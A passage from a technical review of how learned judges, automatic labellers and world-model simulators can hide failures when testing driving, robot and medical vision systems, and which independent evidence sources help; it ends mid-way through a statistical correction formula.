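A judge may also miss a mistake that it could have recognized. According to *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), popular VLM judges make little use of the image and tend to prefer the more informative answer, even if it is false. In one example, a VLM preferred the false answer when judging two answers about a person's name, but when asked the question directly, it correctly replied that the image did not show the name. Setting the expected answer before the VLM is given the detector's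 output, as in VLTest, could prevent this mistake, but not if the VLM cannot detect the pedestrian either.

### Labels from a larger model

Learned judges also appear in tests that use real photographs. Labelling driving data by hand is slow, so developers often have a large model draw the boxes that a smaller model learns from. The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) describes one such system, UP-VL. It uses an existing vision-language model to identify objects and then groups the results across space and time into three-dimensional boxes, without human labels.

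If the developer tests the smaller model on labels made in the same way, the large model becomes the label oracle. If the large model misses the pedestrian with the mirror, the test set contains no box for her. A detector that also misses her then loses no points, while a better detector that finds her is penalized for a false alarm. If the large model also labelled the training data, the smaller one may have learned to ignore such people.

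*Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) explains that when two sets of labels follow different conventions, the model whose training labels most resemble the test labels scores highest, even if another set of labels is better. The study therefore also compares its models on independently labelled data.

Automatic labels can omit many objects. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) compared them with human labels on VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. One labelling model, YOLO-World, gives each box a confidence score, and the user sets a threshold below which boxes are discarded. With a threshold of 0.5, about 79% of its boxes were correct, and it found about 79% of the objects that people had labelled. With a threshold of 0.8, 94% of the boxes were correct, but it found only 56% of the objects.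 The stricter threshold leaves fewer wrong boxes but drops the objects that YOLO-World detects with the least confidence, and these may also be hard for the detector under test.

Driving images seem especially difficult to label automatically. The same study trained detectors on automatic and human labels, and the performance gap was largest on BDD, a set of driving images. The suggested reason is that the labelling models had seen few pictures taken from a car. This result concerns training labels, but labels with the same omissions would also weaken a test.

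Having people review the labels may not solve the problem. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labelled short texts, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Llama averaged 0.79 out of 1 when graded against labels people had made with its suggestions, about 0.35 higher than against labels made without suggestions. These were subjective judgements, and people are less likely to accept a wrong suggestion about whether a pedestrian is present. But a reviewer who mainly checks the boxes already on the screen could overlook a pedestrian who has no box.

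A large labelling model can also have an advantage over the detector it helps to test, because it works on recorded video and can use later frames in which the pedestrian has come closer or put the mirror down. The detector has to produce its output before those frames exist. The labelling model can therefore reveal the detector's mistake even if both would misread the first frame.

No published study appears to measure how many of a driving detector's errors are missed when its test set is labelled automatically. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the detector's score would be too high, because the labelling model is usually more accurate than the detector. The score would probably be most inflated for a detector that was also trained on that model's labels, and least inflated where the labelling model has information that the detector lacks.

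## Do learned driving and robot simulators show the failures that would really happen?

The tests described so far end once the model has received an image and returned an answer. In a car, the answer affects what the car does next, and the car's movement changes what the camera sees. A world model lets a tester include this loop because it predicts how the scene will look after each action. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such interactive models from those that continue a video without accounting for actions.

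A test in a world model usually works like this:

1. The simulator starts from a camera image, often a real one.
2. The system under test processes the image and chooses an action, such as braking or closing a gripper.
3. The world model predicts the next frames from the earlier frames and the action.
4. The system receives the predicted frames in place of camera images and chooses its next action. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the test ends.
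5. A judge, often a VLM, scores the finished video.

Robotics researchers call the system under test a policy, meaning a network that turns camera images into actions. In these tests, the policy, the simulator and the judge are all learned models, and sometimes one model fills all three roles. Cosmos Policy, a robot model, chooses actions, predicts the images that will follow and scores each prediction by how well the task is going. If it has not learned that a loose grip drops a cup, it can choose the loose grip, predict that the cup stays in the gripper and give that prediction a high score.

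These tests cover perception and action together. If a simulated car hits the pedestrian with the mirror, the detector may have missed her, or the planning software may have braked too late. The detector could also miss her without causing a collision, if the car happened to be turning into another street. The number of simulated collisions is therefore a poor estimate of the detector's error rate, although it is closer to what matters for safety.

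The loop can also hide a failure. If the world model drops the pedestrian from the scene as the car approaches, the video shows an empty road and a safe drive. Small errors also accumulate. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chains together 20 to 30 predicted segments to simulate one robot task. If each segment had a 98% chance of being accurate, a chain of 25 would be accurate throughout only about 60% of the time.

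### Why a simulator might favour success

Most recorded drives end safely, and most recorded robot demonstrations end in success, partly because researchers filter out the failures. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, argue that this can cause "optimism bias", in which a simulator predicts success for actions that should fail.

A short proof by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, shows why the training data may not prevent this. Suppose that in every recorded situation *x*, the robot took only one action, π(*x*). Take any model *f*(*x*, *a*) that predicts success from the situation and the action, and replace it with

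*h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, π(*x*)),

which ignores the action it is given. The two models make the same prediction for every recorded example, so the recordings give no reason to prefer the first.

For example, if drivers in the recordings always brake when a pedestrian steps into the road, a simulator could learn that such scenes end safely without learning that the braking makes them safe. When the car under test fails to brake, the simulator may still predict a safe ending. The proof shows only that the recordings don't rule out this mistake. A trained network may avoid it by learning from similar situations in which drivers acted differently.

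### Testing a simulator on verified failures

To find out how often the mistake occurs, Xu and colleagues needed actions whose true outcomes they knew. They used LIBERO, a conventional robot-arm simulator with hand-written physics. They altered the actions partway through successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early, and ran each altered sequence in LIBERO. For the LIBERO-Goal group of tasks, this produced 484 failures and 1,196 successes.

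The released version of Cosmos Policy gave success-like values (above 0.5) to 79% of the failures but only about 70% of the successes. A randomly chosen success had a 49.7% chance of receiving a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, which is no better than a coin toss.

The team's method, CureWM, fine-tunes the world model on both kinds of altered sequences, paired with their verified outcomes. Four models trained this way gave success-like values to between 30% and 43% of the failures. The table compares the main one with a model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary data. The altered sequences used for training came only from LIBERO-Goal, so the other rows show how well the repair transfers.

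| Task group | Failures given success-like values | Successes given failure-like values | Chance that a success scores above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 50% → 74% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 52% → 63% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99% → 99% | 48% → 49% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the repaired model flagged about 240 more failures but also raised about 84 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile for a tester who can check the alarms. The improvement was much smaller on the other tasks. A low rate of optimism can also mislead. On LIBERO-10, both models gave low values to almost everything, so they rarely mistook a failure for a success, but they could not tell failures from successes. The LIBERO-Goal result may also be somewhat too favorable, because only 53 of the 484 failures came from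 demonstrations that neither model had trained on.

Adding failures from the robot's own attempts to the training data helped much less than adding failures from altered demonstrations. Xu and colleagues compared 140 of each. The average difference between the values of successes and failures was only 0.014 after training on the robot's own failures, compared with 0.124 after training on the altered demonstrations. An altered demonstration begins exactly like a successful one, so the model can learn which change caused the failure. However, the two sets also contained different kinds of failure, which could explain some of the gap.

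The team also tested Ctrl-World, a world model that generates video, on a physical robot arm that had to move a cup. An automatic measure classed a predicted ending as success-like if it was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. When the model had trained only on successful attempts, its predicted endings were success-like for 27 of 30 failed attempts. After repair with CureWM, they were success-like for 10 of 30. Three raters judged 15 of the failing sequences and found fewer predicted successes than the automatic measure, 8 compared with 13 before the repair and 0 compared with 6 after it.

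The automatic measure therefore exaggerated the problem, but the raters also saw an improvement. The samples are small, and repairing the model on the cup task did not clearly help it pick up a cube.

### Large differences between simulators

*MiraBench* compares 12 versions of world models, some of which take motor commands and others written instructions. Yang and colleagues give each model actions that should fail in six ways, such as a weak grip or a tilted wrist. A model's score is the share of these actions that fail in its videos. Scores range from 12.8% to 87.2%.

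A model could do well on normal tasks and still miss most failures. Kling 3.0 Omni, a commercial video generator, completed every normal task in its videos but showed only 35.9% of the failures. Training on more successes seemed to make the problem worse. Fine-tuning the smaller DreamDojo model on recordings of one robot raised the share of normal tasks it completed from 14% to 92%, but lowered its failure score from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger DreamDojo model's failure score was 12.8% with or without fine-tuning.

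Wan 2.1, a general video generator, has the highest score, but this may not mean that it models failure better. In a pilot study, people judged only 7% of its videos of failing actions to be physically plausible. It may score well because a generator that cannot produce a convincing video of success will seldom show success, whatever the robot does.

Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model. With 39 cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 27% for the lowest score and 73% to 94% for the highest. The gap between these two models is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the models that scored 46% and 56% is uncertain. VLMs also did the scoring, and they agreed with expert labels a little more than 85% of the time.

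Yang and colleagues count the altered actions as failures because of how they were made. Xu and colleagues borrowed the same kinds of alteration and ran the altered sequences, and 1,196 of the 1,680 in LIBERO-Goal still succeeded. Many of these alterations were deliberately mild, so a much smaller share of the actions labeled as failures in *MiraBench* would probably have succeeded. But if any would have, a simulator that correctly showed the success would lose points for optimism.

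### How can a ranking be right and the failure rate wrong?

Optimistic simulators can still be useful for comparing systems. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight robot policies that already had scores from RoboArena, a large benchmark with physical robots. Each policy acted inside a world model for 30 seconds at a time, starting from images taken from the real tests. GPT-4o scored the 4,186 resulting videos from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with their real scores, and at 0.944 when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge. The comparison with GPT-4o took only about 100 hours on a single high-end processor.

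The individual scores were much less accurate. When people checked about 100 of the videos, GPT-4o's scores averaged about one point higher than theirs. It gave some videos a 4 or 5, meaning success or near success, although almost nothing in the scene had changed. The scoring rules are also deliberately lenient. If an object falls apart in the simulation when the robot touches it, the policy receives 3 points because the world model caused the problem. This makes the comparison fairer, but the score no longer measures how often the robot would succeed.

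An error that shifts every system's score by the same amount doesn't change the correlation. Adding one point to all eight averages would leave it at 0.989. A simulator can therefore omit a kind of failure without lowering the correlation. Suppose three driving systems really fail in 6, 7 and 9 of every 10,000 situations, and five of each system's failures involve people carrying mirrors. If the simulator never produces such people, it shows only 1, 2 and 4 failures. The ranking is right and the correlation is exactly 1, but the best system's simulated failure rate is one sixth of its real rate.

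Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, an early version of the work now called WorldGym, found both kinds of result. They compared success rates in their world model with those in LIBERO, another simulator, rather than with those on a physical robot. They tested a trained policy on four groups of tasks, then added random noise to its actions, which made it fail almost every time.

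| Policy | Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, LIBERO-Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| Trained, LIBERO-Object | 72% | 56% |
| Trained, LIBERO-Goal | 56% | 28% |
| Trained, LIBERO-Long | 47% | 16% |
| Low noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| Medium noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| High noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The world model put the four task groups and the three noise levels in the right order. For the noisy policies, the two sets of success rates have a correlation of 0.96, even though the world model's are several times too high.

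The world model's ranking no longer matches LIBERO's when the two halves of the table are combined. Averaged over the four groups, the trained policy succeeded 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. With low noise, it succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the world model. The standard errors are as large as 16 percentage points, so the noisy policy's higher score in the world model may be due to chance, but the world model clearly failed to show how much worse that policy is. Its training data included the trained policy's attempts but not the noisy ones. The errors were most optimistic for this unfamiliar behaviour, and a car that is about to crash may also be doing something that is rare in the simulator's training data.

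The judge was probably not the main cause. Quevedo and colleagues also used GPT-4o, and it rarely called a failure a success when they tested it on recorded videos with known outcomes. But Jeon and colleagues found it lenient on generated videos. The studies are hard to compare directly because they used different instructions and scoring scales, but a tester should check a judge on videos from the simulator as well as on real ones.

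Ma and colleagues compare simulated and real outcomes in more detail. Their benchmark contains 2,989 recorded attempts by physical robots at eight tasks, including successes and failures. People scored simulated attempts from 0 to 3, giving a 2 or 3 only if the attempt ended the same way as the real one. The simulators that agreed best with reality followed the robot's actions faithfully over a long period, but did not always have the most realistic images. Their own model, GigaWorld-1, improved on strong competitors by 14.9% on the main measure of agreement.

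Agreement on individual attempts is stronger evidence than a correlation between averages. But like a judge's average accuracy, it can be high despite missed failures when most real attempts succeed. A safety tester would therefore need the agreement rate for real failures alone. Even a perfect simulator would not reach 100%, because two real attempts from the same starting position can end differently.

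Good rankings are also weak evidence about how a system will perform in places where nobody has tested it. Jeon and colleagues edited their starting images to show spacecraft, mines and disaster sites, and the policies' scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard, which comes from tests in ordinary surroundings. The result could mean that the simulator predicts performance in a mine, or that adding a mine to the background barely changed its predictions.

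### Steering a simulator towards failure

A world model can generate many possible futures from the same image and actions, and a rare failure may appear in very few of them. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for such failures directly. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into video. The same starting image, actions and noise always produce the same video, so the program can look for noise that leads to a failure.

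The tester first describes the bad outcome in words, such as coffee beans spilling onto the table. The world model generates a video, and a VLM answers yes or no to whether the outcome occurred. The program calculates

score = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P is the probability that the VLM gives to each answer. It then changes the noise slightly in the direction that should raise the score and generates a new video, repeating this 10 times for the robot tasks and 20 times for driving.

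This search can produce nonsense, such as vehicles that warp as they move, so a second part of the score penalizes noise that no longer looks random. For example, if the noise consists of *D* numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares should stay close to √*D*. The driving model uses 921,600 numbers, so this value should be close to 960.

Seo and colleagues measured recall, the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces. They recorded 100 failed attempts by a robot arm at six tasks and gave the world model the first image and the actions from each attempt. People judged that 54% of the generated videos showed a failure without steering and 94% did with it.

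Recall does not count false alarms, and steering also produced failures for some actions that had succeeded in reality. The researchers argue that some of these actions were risky and had succeeded by luck. A further experiment supports this. When they retrained a robot policy with less weight on demonstrations that the simulator could steer to failure, its success rate rose from 39% to 71%. They also tried the method on a simple simulated car whose possible movements they knew exactly. Steering found most of the action sequences that could end in a crash, with few false alarms, but without the penalty on unusual noise it predicted many crashes that could not happen.

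Steering can produce only outcomes that the simulator has learned to generate. Before the robot test, the team fine-tuned the world model on 100 to 250 recorded attempts per task, including failures. They also fine-tuned Vista, a driving model, on videos of collisions. They could not steer the original Vista, which had not trained on collisions, into producing one. In one example, the other vehicle disappeared instead. A tester could not use the method to find out whether a car's mirror would hit the pedestrian if the simulator had never learned what such a collision looks like.

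The 94% figure also applies only to the robot arm. For driving, the researchers used other learned models to score how well each video matched the description of the event, and they did not report recall. Like other searches for failures, steering cannot give a failure rate. It is also slow, taking about 30 minutes for a 2.5-second driving video.

### Waymo's simulator and its 2026 recalls

Most of the measurements above come from robot arms. Waymo claims its driving simulator can generate scenes its fleet never recorded, but a tester would also need to know how often the simulator predicts a crash when a real car, taking the same actions, would crash.

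In May and June 2026, Waymo issued recalls because its cars had problems with flooded roads and closed construction zones. These problems remained after testing, but that does not show that the simulator was to blame. Waymo may never have simulated these situations, or the simulator may have produced safe outcomes that would not have happened in reality. Or the simulator may have reproduced the problem correctly and Waymo had not yet fixed it. To find out, an investigator would need the results of any simulated tests from before the recalls and recordings of the cars on the real roads.

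## Which kinds of evidence are independent of the loop?

Evidence is independent of the loop if its errors have different causes from those of the model under test, the generator and the judge. Recordings from real roads would help because the depth of a real flood, for example, does not depend on what a simulator has learned. No source is completely independent, but a tester can assess how close one comes by listing the things that could mislead the model and asking whether each could also mislead the source.

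A human label is independent of the detector's training data but not of its camera. The detector might miss the pedestrian with the mirror because its training images contained no carried mirrors. A VLM trained on similar images may miss her for the same reason, but a person looking at the image will probably notice her head and legs. If the detector misses her because the street is too dark, the person may miss her too, since both rely on the same pixels.

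### Failures recorded on the road

A failure recorded in operation can avoid all three ways a test hides errors. The scene occurred, so it doesn't matter whether a generator can produce it or a validator would accept it, and the outcome can reveal the correct answer. In Tempe, the collision showed that Elaine Herzberg was in the road, regardless of how the car's software had interpreted her.

These records also have gaps, some of which depend on the model. An error enters the record only if somebody or something else notices it, such as a safety driver who brakes. If a detector misses a pedestrian who then stays on the sidewalk, there is no incident and probably nobody checks the footage. Fleets also record far more video than people can watch. If the detector selects the clips for review, those in its blind spots will tend to go unwatched.

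Road data also show a failure only after people have faced the hazard, as they had before Waymo's 2026 recalls. A company can reduce the danger by running a new detector in a car that a person drives and comparing the detector's output with the driver's actions. But the driver's braking reveals only errors that call for braking, and the rarest situations will still be almost absent from the data.

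### Rebuilding scenes in a real car

A tester who doesn't want to wait can stage the scene, for instance by having someone carry a mirror across a closed test track. The tester then knows the correct answer without using a learned judge, and the camera records a real image.

In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) used staging to check a generated test. Their tool, ISU-Test, renders car interiors from three-dimensional models of the cabin, the driver, luggage and a child seat. A VLM answers 12 questions about each image, such as whether the driver's seat belt is fastened. The correct answer is known because the program placed the belt. A search algorithm then alters and recombines the scenes that caused the most errors. For the lighter of two BMW prototypes, 62% of the scenes from this search caused at least one wrong answer,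 compared with 30% of random scenes.

The team then drew 53 scenes at random from the passes and failures and rebuilt them in a real car, with three volunteers as drivers, real luggage and a doll as the baby. This took up to six hours. Three people who had not worked on the tool confirmed that every photograph showed the same situation as its rendered version. For 89% of the features compared, the prototype was either right about both the photograph and the rendered image or wrong about both.

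That figure measures agreement, not the share of failures that recurred in the real car. Agreement is high whenever a model is usually right, even if its failures don't recur. Suppose a model gets 8% of the questions wrong on rendered scenes and 3% wrong on real ones, but never gets the same question wrong in both. Agreement is still 89%, although none of the rendered failures carried over.

The mismatches were most common for luggage in the back, which the front seats partly hid, and for drivers wearing a black shirt under the belt. Sorokin and Friedl suggest that a black belt is easier to overlook in the rendered image. A tester could correct the renderer for such cases, but would not have known about them without the real car.

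Staging removes the need for a learned validator or label oracle, but it closes a coverage gap only for scenes that someone has thought of and can set up safely. It is also slow, and a scene with a moving car, a crossing pedestrian and specific weather would take much longer to stage than one with a parked car.

### Scenes built from geometry and physics

The rendered half of ISU-Test is also partly independent evidence. A renderer calculates an image from shapes, materials and light sources that people have specified. It can render a pedestrian carrying a mirror as easily as one carrying a shopping bag, even if few photographs show such a scene, and it can calculate the reflection from the geometry.

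Exact labels are a further advantage of rendered scenes, but a learned generator can easily make those labels wrong by changing the image. Sorokin and Friedl tried several image generators to make their rendered scenes look more realistic, but left the method out because the generators sometimes moved the driver's arms or changed the camera's viewpoint in preliminary experiments.

A hand-built scene can still contain learned parts. The drivers' bodies in ISU-Test come from SMPL-X, a model that learned human shapes from thousands of 3D scans. A posture missing from those scans may also be missing from the test. But the VLMs learned from photographs and text, so their gaps probably have partly different causes.

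The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken this approach furthest in medicine. Its researchers argue that a generator trained on medical images cannot learn what those images do not record. A mammogram, for example, flattens the breast into a single X-ray image, in which dense tissue can hide a tumor. In *T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues, 2025), they add that such a generator inherits the annotators' mistakes and can repeat biases against groups with few examples, which are the groups that most need synthetic data. They cite an experiment in which generators trained on simulated medical images failed to reproduce several clinically relevant features.

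The FDA's method starts with the anatomy instead. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, describe the steps:

1. A program builds a random digital breast from rules about glands, fat and other tissue, with a chosen density. In half of the cases, it inserts a mass of known size and density.
2. A physics program compresses the breast, as a mammography machine would.
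3. Another program follows simulated X-rays through the tissue to a virtual copy of a commercial detector.
4. The model under test examines the resulting image, and the tester compares its answer with the known anatomy.

The team made 1,200 digital breasts in this way. They then trained a classifier on 410 mammograms from real patients and tested it on the simulated ones. This classifier did worse than those trained on simulated images but showed similar trends, finding large and dense masses more easily than small and faint ones. The result is reasonable evidence that the simulation can show which cases are harder, but it does not establish how often the classifier would miss a tumor in a clinic. Sizikova and colleagues warn that the results may not indicate absolute performance.

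One objection to hand-built scenes is that they contain only what their builders imagined. The dataset that Sizikova and colleagues released has no clusters of microcalcifications, the tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, so no test on it can reveal that a model misses them. The researchers acknowledge that their simulation may lack some of the variation among patients.

*An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, by Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues, illustrates both sides of this objection. The team tested a detector meant to warn pilots of small aircraft about other objects in the air. Their test scenes combined six kinds of flying object, from an airliner to a flock of geese, with six skies and three types of ground. At first the detector raised many false alarms over cities. Adding haze to the scenes reduced the false alarms, so leaving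 it out had made the test harder than reality.

The team reports verifying eight of the nine observations it made about the detector from the tests. Real footage supported about four of these, two of them only by analogy, because the recordings showed houses but no mountains. For most of the others, the team relied on its knowledge of how the detector works. For example, the detector discards small shapes as noise, which explains why it missed the geese.

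In the rendered scenes, the detector often missed slow objects. Murschitz and colleagues then searched their real recordings for a similar case and found a hovering drone that the detector had trouble with. Nobody had labelled that segment, a few hundred frames in gigabytes of video, because nobody had considered it critical. They could not say how many other weaknesses neither the rendered scenes nor the real recordings had revealed.

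### Checking labels with another sensor

A second sensor can supply the correct answer for a real recording. Lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and a thermal camera records heat, so both work in the dark. In Tempe, the Uber vehicle's radar detected Herzberg long before the software identified her.

The mirror example shows why a tester should ask what causes each sensor's errors instead of counting sensors. A laser pulse that hits the mirror bounces away towards the street, so the lidar may report open space where the person's torso is. The same reflection can therefore cause errors in both the camera and the lidar. A thermal camera would do better because it records heat radiation, most of which ordinary glass blocks. In its image, the mirror would look like a cool panel with a warm head above it and warm legs below.

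Someone or something also has to decide which lidar points belong to a pedestrian. If a neural network does this, and it learned from boxes that annotators drew on camera images, any rule the annotators followed about half-hidden people will affect both the detector and its reference.

This kind of check works only for scenes that physically existed, because lidar cannot measure an invented street. A world model can generate lidar data to match its video, but those data come from the same learned model and inherit its mistakes.

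### People who label without seeing the model's answer

People can label invented scenes as well as real ones, and good evidence suggests that their errors differ from those of networks. People and networks mostly made different mistakes on Geirhos and colleagues' line drawings and mixed pictures, and people easily answered the MMVP questions that most VLMs failed. Human labels can therefore correct many of a learned judge's errors, and a person can keep a fair image that a validator would discard.

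Most of this benefit depends on the person not seeing the model's answer first. In the text-labelling experiment described earlier, people who saw Llama's suggestions produced labels much closer to Llama's. A reviewer who starts from the detector's boxes is no longer an independent source of evidence, even though the reviewer's eyesight and experience are independent of the detector.

People can err on the same ambiguous images as models. Both can miss a person who is wearing a dark coat at night, standing behind a parked van or filmed by a low-resolution camera. Adding annotators doesn't help if they all look at the same pixels, and a unanimous vote may give false confidence. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which their two raters disagreed about validity. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the cases in which a detector might fail.

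For real video, the tester can give annotators information that the detector did not have, such as later frames or a thermal recording. If a generated image shows a dark shape that could be a person or a post, there may be no correct answer, because the image does not record a real scene. The best the tester can do is report such images separately instead of counting them as passes.

### Hazard lists

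These label checks don't help with scenes that nobody has made. To fill such coverage gaps, testers can use hazard lists, some of which come from accident records. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) justifies its choice of lane-keeping as a test subject by citing a US government report in which crashes where cars leave the road rank first in cost, at $15 billion, and second in frequency.

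Accident records are independent of a generator's training images, but most describe human drivers' mistakes. A driver who sees a head and a pair of legs beside a mirror will usually brake, so the records may never include this scene, even though it could be dangerous for a car that relies on a detector.

Engineering analysis can find hazards that have not yet caused an accident. Murschitz and colleagues point to CV-HAZOP, a checklist for computer vision based on the hazard and operability study, in which engineers apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "other than" to each part of a system. Applying "more" to an object's reflectivity gives a surface so shiny that it shows only its surroundings, which is close to the mirror scene.

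A list does not test anything by itself. If the tester gives its entries to an image generator, the generator may still draw the mirror incorrectly, and the validator may still discard the result. The engineers can also overlook a hazard. If they ask a language model to write the list, it may leave out things similar to those the generator leaves out, since both learned from similar captions and text.

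### Planting known errors

A tester can also measure a judge directly by giving it cases whose correct verdicts are known. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. If the judge grades a detector's answers, the tester could take scenes with verified labels, submit a wrong answer for each, and count how many the judge reports. To check a validator, the tester could add real photographs of unusual but fair scenes to its input and count how many it discards.

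Xu and colleagues' experiment with altered robot actions worked this way. In it, Cosmos Policy gave success-like values to most of the verified failures, an error that the model's own predictions could not have revealed.

Planting errors in randomly chosen scenes can make a judge look far better than it is. In the earlier worked example, the judge errs on 0.1% of easy scenes and 40% of hard ones, and hard scenes make up 5% of the total. This judge would catch about 98% of the randomly planted errors but only 62% of the detector's own errors, because nearly all of those are in hard scenes.

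The tester can reduce this bias by planting errors in scenes similar to those where earlier detectors are known to have failed, such as in recorded incidents or staged tests. Identifying those failures requires some of the outside evidence already described. Planting errors also cannot reveal a coverage gap, because the tester chooses the scenes.

### Does a second generator, judge or simulator help?

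The easiest remedies are a second generator, a second judge or a model from another vendor. They remove mistakes peculiar to one model, but earlier results suggest that much of the overlap in errors remains. When Wiles and colleagues switched generators, the classifier still mistook flies on flowers for bees, although its failure rate on plain pictures of flies changed greatly. Zhang found that VLMs from different families tended to be insensitive to the same images. A new vendor usually trains a similar network on similar data, so the likely causes of shared errors remain.

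Conventional driving simulators give the idea a fairer test, because separate teams write their physics and graphics by hand. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene as simple as possible, with a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. In each simulator, a search program produced 400 scenarios that ended in a collision or a near miss. The team called a scenario unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian, then repeated every scenario in the other simulator.

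| Simulator that produced the scenario | Result there | Scenarios | Unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Unsafe | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| PreScan | Pedestrian detected | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | Unsafe | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | Pedestrian detected | 164 | 0 |

Many of the differences had little to do with perception. Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, the system detected the pedestrian. The simulators also animated running differently, with people swinging their arms in one and pumping them like sprinters in the other.

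A second simulator can expose hidden failures, but only if the tester reruns the passes as well as the failures. A tester who used only PreScan would have recorded 38 detections that became misses in Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues did not stage the scenes physically, so we cannot tell from their results which simulator was right.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast, simple simulators with slow, detailed ones for two driving systems. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, but mostly because both reported a pass. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both. When the team later reran a sample of the simple simulators' passes in the detailed ones, 20% failed in an emergency-braking test and 16% in a highway test. These rates are higher than ordinary driving would produce, because the scenarios came from a search for failures.

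In the braking test, the simple simulator gave the driving software the true positions of obstacles instead of lidar data. Perception errors could not occur, so passing the test gave no evidence about perception. A second simulator is useful for checking a failure only if it can reproduce the cause of that failure.

How a tester combines two simulators also matters. Biagiola and colleagues call their pair "digital siblings" and multiply the two failure probabilities, so a kind of road counts as a failure only if the car leaves its lane in both. They compared the results with a third simulator, which models a real one-sixteenth-scale electric car. In four of six cases, the pair predicted that simulator's failures better than either sibling did alone.

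This rule suits a search for failures because it removes many that only one simulator produces, but it is the wrong rule for arguing that failures are rare. If a car leaves the road every time in one simulator and never in the other, the product is zero and the failure is left out of the result. A cautious tester would count a failure in either simulator until somebody had investigated it. The reference in this study is also a simulator, so the result does not show how well the siblings predict failures of the physical car.

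It is also hard to know in advance which simulators to combine. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search for roads on which a lane-keeping network fails in two simulators at once. The researchers then ran a sample of these roads five times in a third simulator and called a failure valid if it occurred every time. For a network called DAVE-2, 99% of the failures from BeamNG and Donkey Car were valid, compared with 55% of those from BeamNG and Udacity. For another network, TCP, the figures were 25% and 80%, respectively. The third simulator was different for each pair, which may explain some of the difference.

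If well-chosen simulators agree on a failure, that is therefore a good reason to investigate it. Their agreement that a car is safe is much weaker evidence, because the tester defines the same scenes for both. For example, if those scenes contain no mirrors, neither simulator will show a pedestrian carrying one.

### Comparing the sources

The costs in this table are rough judgements for a driving system. They would differ for mammograms, where collecting real images can expose patients to extra radiation.

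| Source | Mechanism it breaks | Remaining weakness | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures recorded in operation | All three, for situations that have occurred | People face the hazard first, and unnoticed errors stay out of the record | Very high for rare events |
| Staged physical tests | Wrongly discarded images and shared misjudgements | Only scenes that people think of and can stage safely | High for each scene |
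| Scenes built from geometry and physics | Shared misjudgements, and coverage gaps that the builders know about | Contain only what the builders included, and may differ from real images | High to build, low for each image |
| Second sensor | Shared misjudgements on real recordings | Some causes mislead both sensors, and invented scenes have no reading | Moderate |
| People who label without seeing the model's answer | Wrongly discarded images and shared misjudgements | People err on the same dark or ambiguous images | Moderate, rising with the number of images |
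| Hazard lists | Coverage gaps, once somebody makes the scenes | Unforeseen hazards, and those that only networks find hard | Low |
| Planted errors | None, but they measure wrongful discarding and misjudgement | Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones | Low once verified scenes exist |
| Second conventional simulator | Some misjudgements and unrealistic outcomes | Both simulators run the same scenes, and neither is known to be right | Moderate |
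| Second generator, judge or vendor | Only errors peculiar to one model | Similar data and methods leave many shared blind spots | Low |

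## How much real evidence is needed, and how can it be combined with generated tests?

Testers usually have a small amount of real evidence and can easily produce a large amount of output from generators and judges. Several statistical methods combine the two, but each corrects only some of the errors that can make a test miss failures. A few thousand human labels may be enough to correct a judge, but showing that a detector handles one rare hazard can take billions of kilometres of driving.

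### Correcting a judge with human labels

Suppose a fleet records 100,000 camera frames, and a learned judge flags the detector's output as wrong on 1.0% of them. The true failure rate could be higher, because the judge misses failures, or lower, because some of its flags are false alarms. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to correct for both. People label a separate random sample of frames, and the judge grades the same frames. If each failure counts as 1 and each pass as 0, then

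estimated failure rate = judge's average on the large sample + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled sample.

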